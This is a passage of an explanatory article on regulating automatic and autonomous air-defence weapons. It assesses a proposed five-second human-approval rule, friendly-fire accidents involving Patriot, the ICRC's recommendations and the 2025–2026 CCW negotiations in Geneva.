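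ARI interprets research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal grasp of a situation, and that more time helps noticeably until about seven. But it also argues that in engagements lasting ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual fire, because no operator can assess a recommendation and overrule it in time. If that is right, five seconds is too short to serve the rule's purpose. ARI partly concedes this, calling five seconds a lower bound that would also require good training and displays.

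The accidents that ARI cites also raise doubts about the proposal. ARI says the operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry estimated about a minute. By either estimate, the crew had more than five seconds and still accepted the computer's mistake. In the F/A-18 accident, a Patriot launcher fired as soon as the crew made it ready. A five-second pause might have helped, but only if the officer in charge had realised that a launch was coming. Patriot might also be exempt from the rule because it defends against ballistic missiles.

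A law would have to specify whether the five seconds apply to each target in a swarm separately or to all of them at once. If each target needs its own five seconds, one operator can deal with 17 drones in 85 seconds. If the five seconds cover all the targets, an operator facing 40 drones has an eighth of a second for each and can realistically only stop the whole system. The law would also have to specify whether destroying an uncrewed drone counts as a "lethal" engagement.

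Most defences would have time for a five-second pause. In the earlier calculations, a subsonic missile leaves 78 seconds for a decision and a supersonic one leaves 21, or about seven if the crew wants time for a second shot. The pause would be too long against a rocket-propelled grenade, whose whole flight is shorter than that, or a small drone detected 500 metres away, which leaves one second.

Congress could therefore exempt only engagements in which the speeds and distances leave less than five seconds, instead of all "time-critical defensive systems". The broader wording would let a company label almost any air defence weapon time-critical. To use the narrower exemption, the company would have to state the detection distance, and a buyer might notice that a sensor little more than 100 metres farther out would give the slow drone's target the full five seconds.

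The proposal might achieve more by making commanders justify acting without human approval than by giving operators five seconds to think. ARI wants human approval to be the legal default, so a commander would need a waiver or exemption to do without it. That could be useful even if five seconds is a poor measure of careful thought. The group also wants each AI system to have a certificate before the Pentagon buys it, listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses it is not fit for. If a camera system's training data included no images of winged drones in fog, the certificate would probably prevent more mistakes than giving an operator five seconds to review a wrong label with a high confidence score.

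### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

Negotiators have discussed similar limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians and fighters indiscriminately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has been one of the main advocates of a binding agreement.

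Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operation, and the situations in which forces use them, for example only where there are no civilians. It also wants a person to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

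A Phalanx that a crew switches on against missiles in an empty stretch of sea could meet all of these conditions, but an automatic gun beside a working airport would probably fail the condition on civilians. The ICRC's position is therefore compatible with automatic defence in the strongest cases, but not with a general permission based on those cases. The American exemption also excludes weapons that target people, but American policy requires senior officials to review such weapons, whereas the ICRC would ban them.

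GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva negotiators' December draft, contained no separate rule for defence. Its definition covered any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. This included systems operating under a standing authorisation, because the draft covered weapons whose targets a person had described in advance. It also included systems that target objects. Automatic defences such as Phalanx therefore seem to have been covered, although the draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

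The draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. In the laws of war, "attack" includes defensive violence against an enemy, so a crew firing an interceptor would have to consider where the wreckage might fall. GGE on LAWS also called on states to provide "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

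Most of these measures resemble what navies already do. The limit on the number of engagements is harder to apply to a saturation attack. If a commander authorised 20 shots and 40 drones came, the system would have to stop halfway or wait for an operator to authorise more, just when the operators were busiest. A commander could avoid this by setting the limit at the number of interceptors available, but that would restrict the system very little.

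Another measure would stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Engineers could still retrain a counter-drone camera to recognise a new model of Shahed if someone approved the update, but the system could not add a new kind of aircraft to its targets by itself during an attack.

In August, commenting on a later draft, the ICRC (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. An exclusion for defensive weapons would presumably have reduced its scope.

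The negotiators adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its text replaced the December draft. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them the following week, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

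Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose what form that control took. On that view, a government could decide that a standing authorisation was enough human control, for defence or for attack.

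The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In their joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked them to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. The members instead agreed to work for two years on an "instrument" whose legal status is still undecided. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

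The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough to adopt new rules. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua cited a Guardian report that Russia had dragged out the talks to block tighter limits and that the United States had also not supported binding rules. More than 100 countries had favoured a new treaty, and Ukraine, which depends on interceptor drones every night, was among those that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

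The group has until 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Governments that rely on automatic air defence may ask for an exclusion, and any treaty member can hold up agreement to get one. If negotiators define the excluded weapons simply as "defensive", they will exempt both Trophy, which has little to shoot at besides incoming rockets and missiles, and Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in crowded airspace.
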